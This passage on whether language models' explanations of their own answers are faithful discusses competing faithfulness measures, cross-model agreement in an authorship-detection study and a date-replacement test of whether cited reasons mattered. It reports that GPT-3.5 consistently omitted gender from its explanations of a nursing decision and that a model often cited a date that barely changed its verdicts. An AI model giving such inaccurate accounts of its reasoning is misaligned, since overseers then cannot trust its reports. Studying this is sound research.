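In a newer study, Dhaini and colleagues ranked self-explanations by two measures of faithfulness, one of them from Madsen and colleagues, and found that such measures can give substantially different results. An explanation that ranks high on one can rank low on another, so anyone who claims that a model explains itself faithfully has to specify the measure.

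### Consistent reasons can be wrong

A simple way to check a model's explanation of its own answer is to ask it again, or ask another model, and compare the explanations. Desai and colleagues made this kind of comparison in a study that asked models whether a person or an AI had written a text and who had supplied its ideas. They asked for explanations at several levels of detail: a list of observations, each with an exact quotation and a reason, then an overall argument, and finally the factor that decided the verdict.

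Desai and colleagues compared the explanations that different models gave for the same text, across 2,854 documents. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the evidence between explanations, and two people checked its work. The models largely cited the same evidence and agreed on whether it pointed to a person or an AI, but they agreed less about which piece had decided the verdict. This suggests that a reader should trust a model's list of evidence more than its claim about which item was decisive, at least in the sense that another model is more likely to confirm the list.

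Explanations can agree, whether between models or across repeated answers from one model, without being faithful. GPT-3.5 left gender out of every explanation of the nursing decision, so its explanations were consistently wrong on this point. Different models may also agree because they learned the same conventional reasons from similar training texts. Disagreement, in turn, does not necessarily mean that an explanation is unfaithful. If the staff's rudeness and the hour's wait would each be enough to make a review negative, neither is the single decisive factor, and a model could name a different one each time without misdescribing its decision.

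Researchers can test whether a stated reason mattered by changing the detail it cites and having the model classify the text again. In 9.5% of its explanations of texts that people had written from their own ideas, Claude Opus 5.5 argued that a date in the text showed it was older than AI writing tools. Desai and colleagues took 190 documents that contained dates and replaced every year with 2026. Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each changed at most four of their 190 verdicts on the prose and at most four on the ideas. Running the same prompt again on the unaltered texts changed as many. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash changed 30 of its verdicts on the ideas, 29 of them from human to AI.

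The date was therefore rarely decisive for the first three models, even though Opus 5.5 regularly cited it. It may still have had some influence, as each of several repeated complaints in a hotel review can. Changing both the date and the other passages the model quoted would show whether the cited evidence as a whole supported the verdict.
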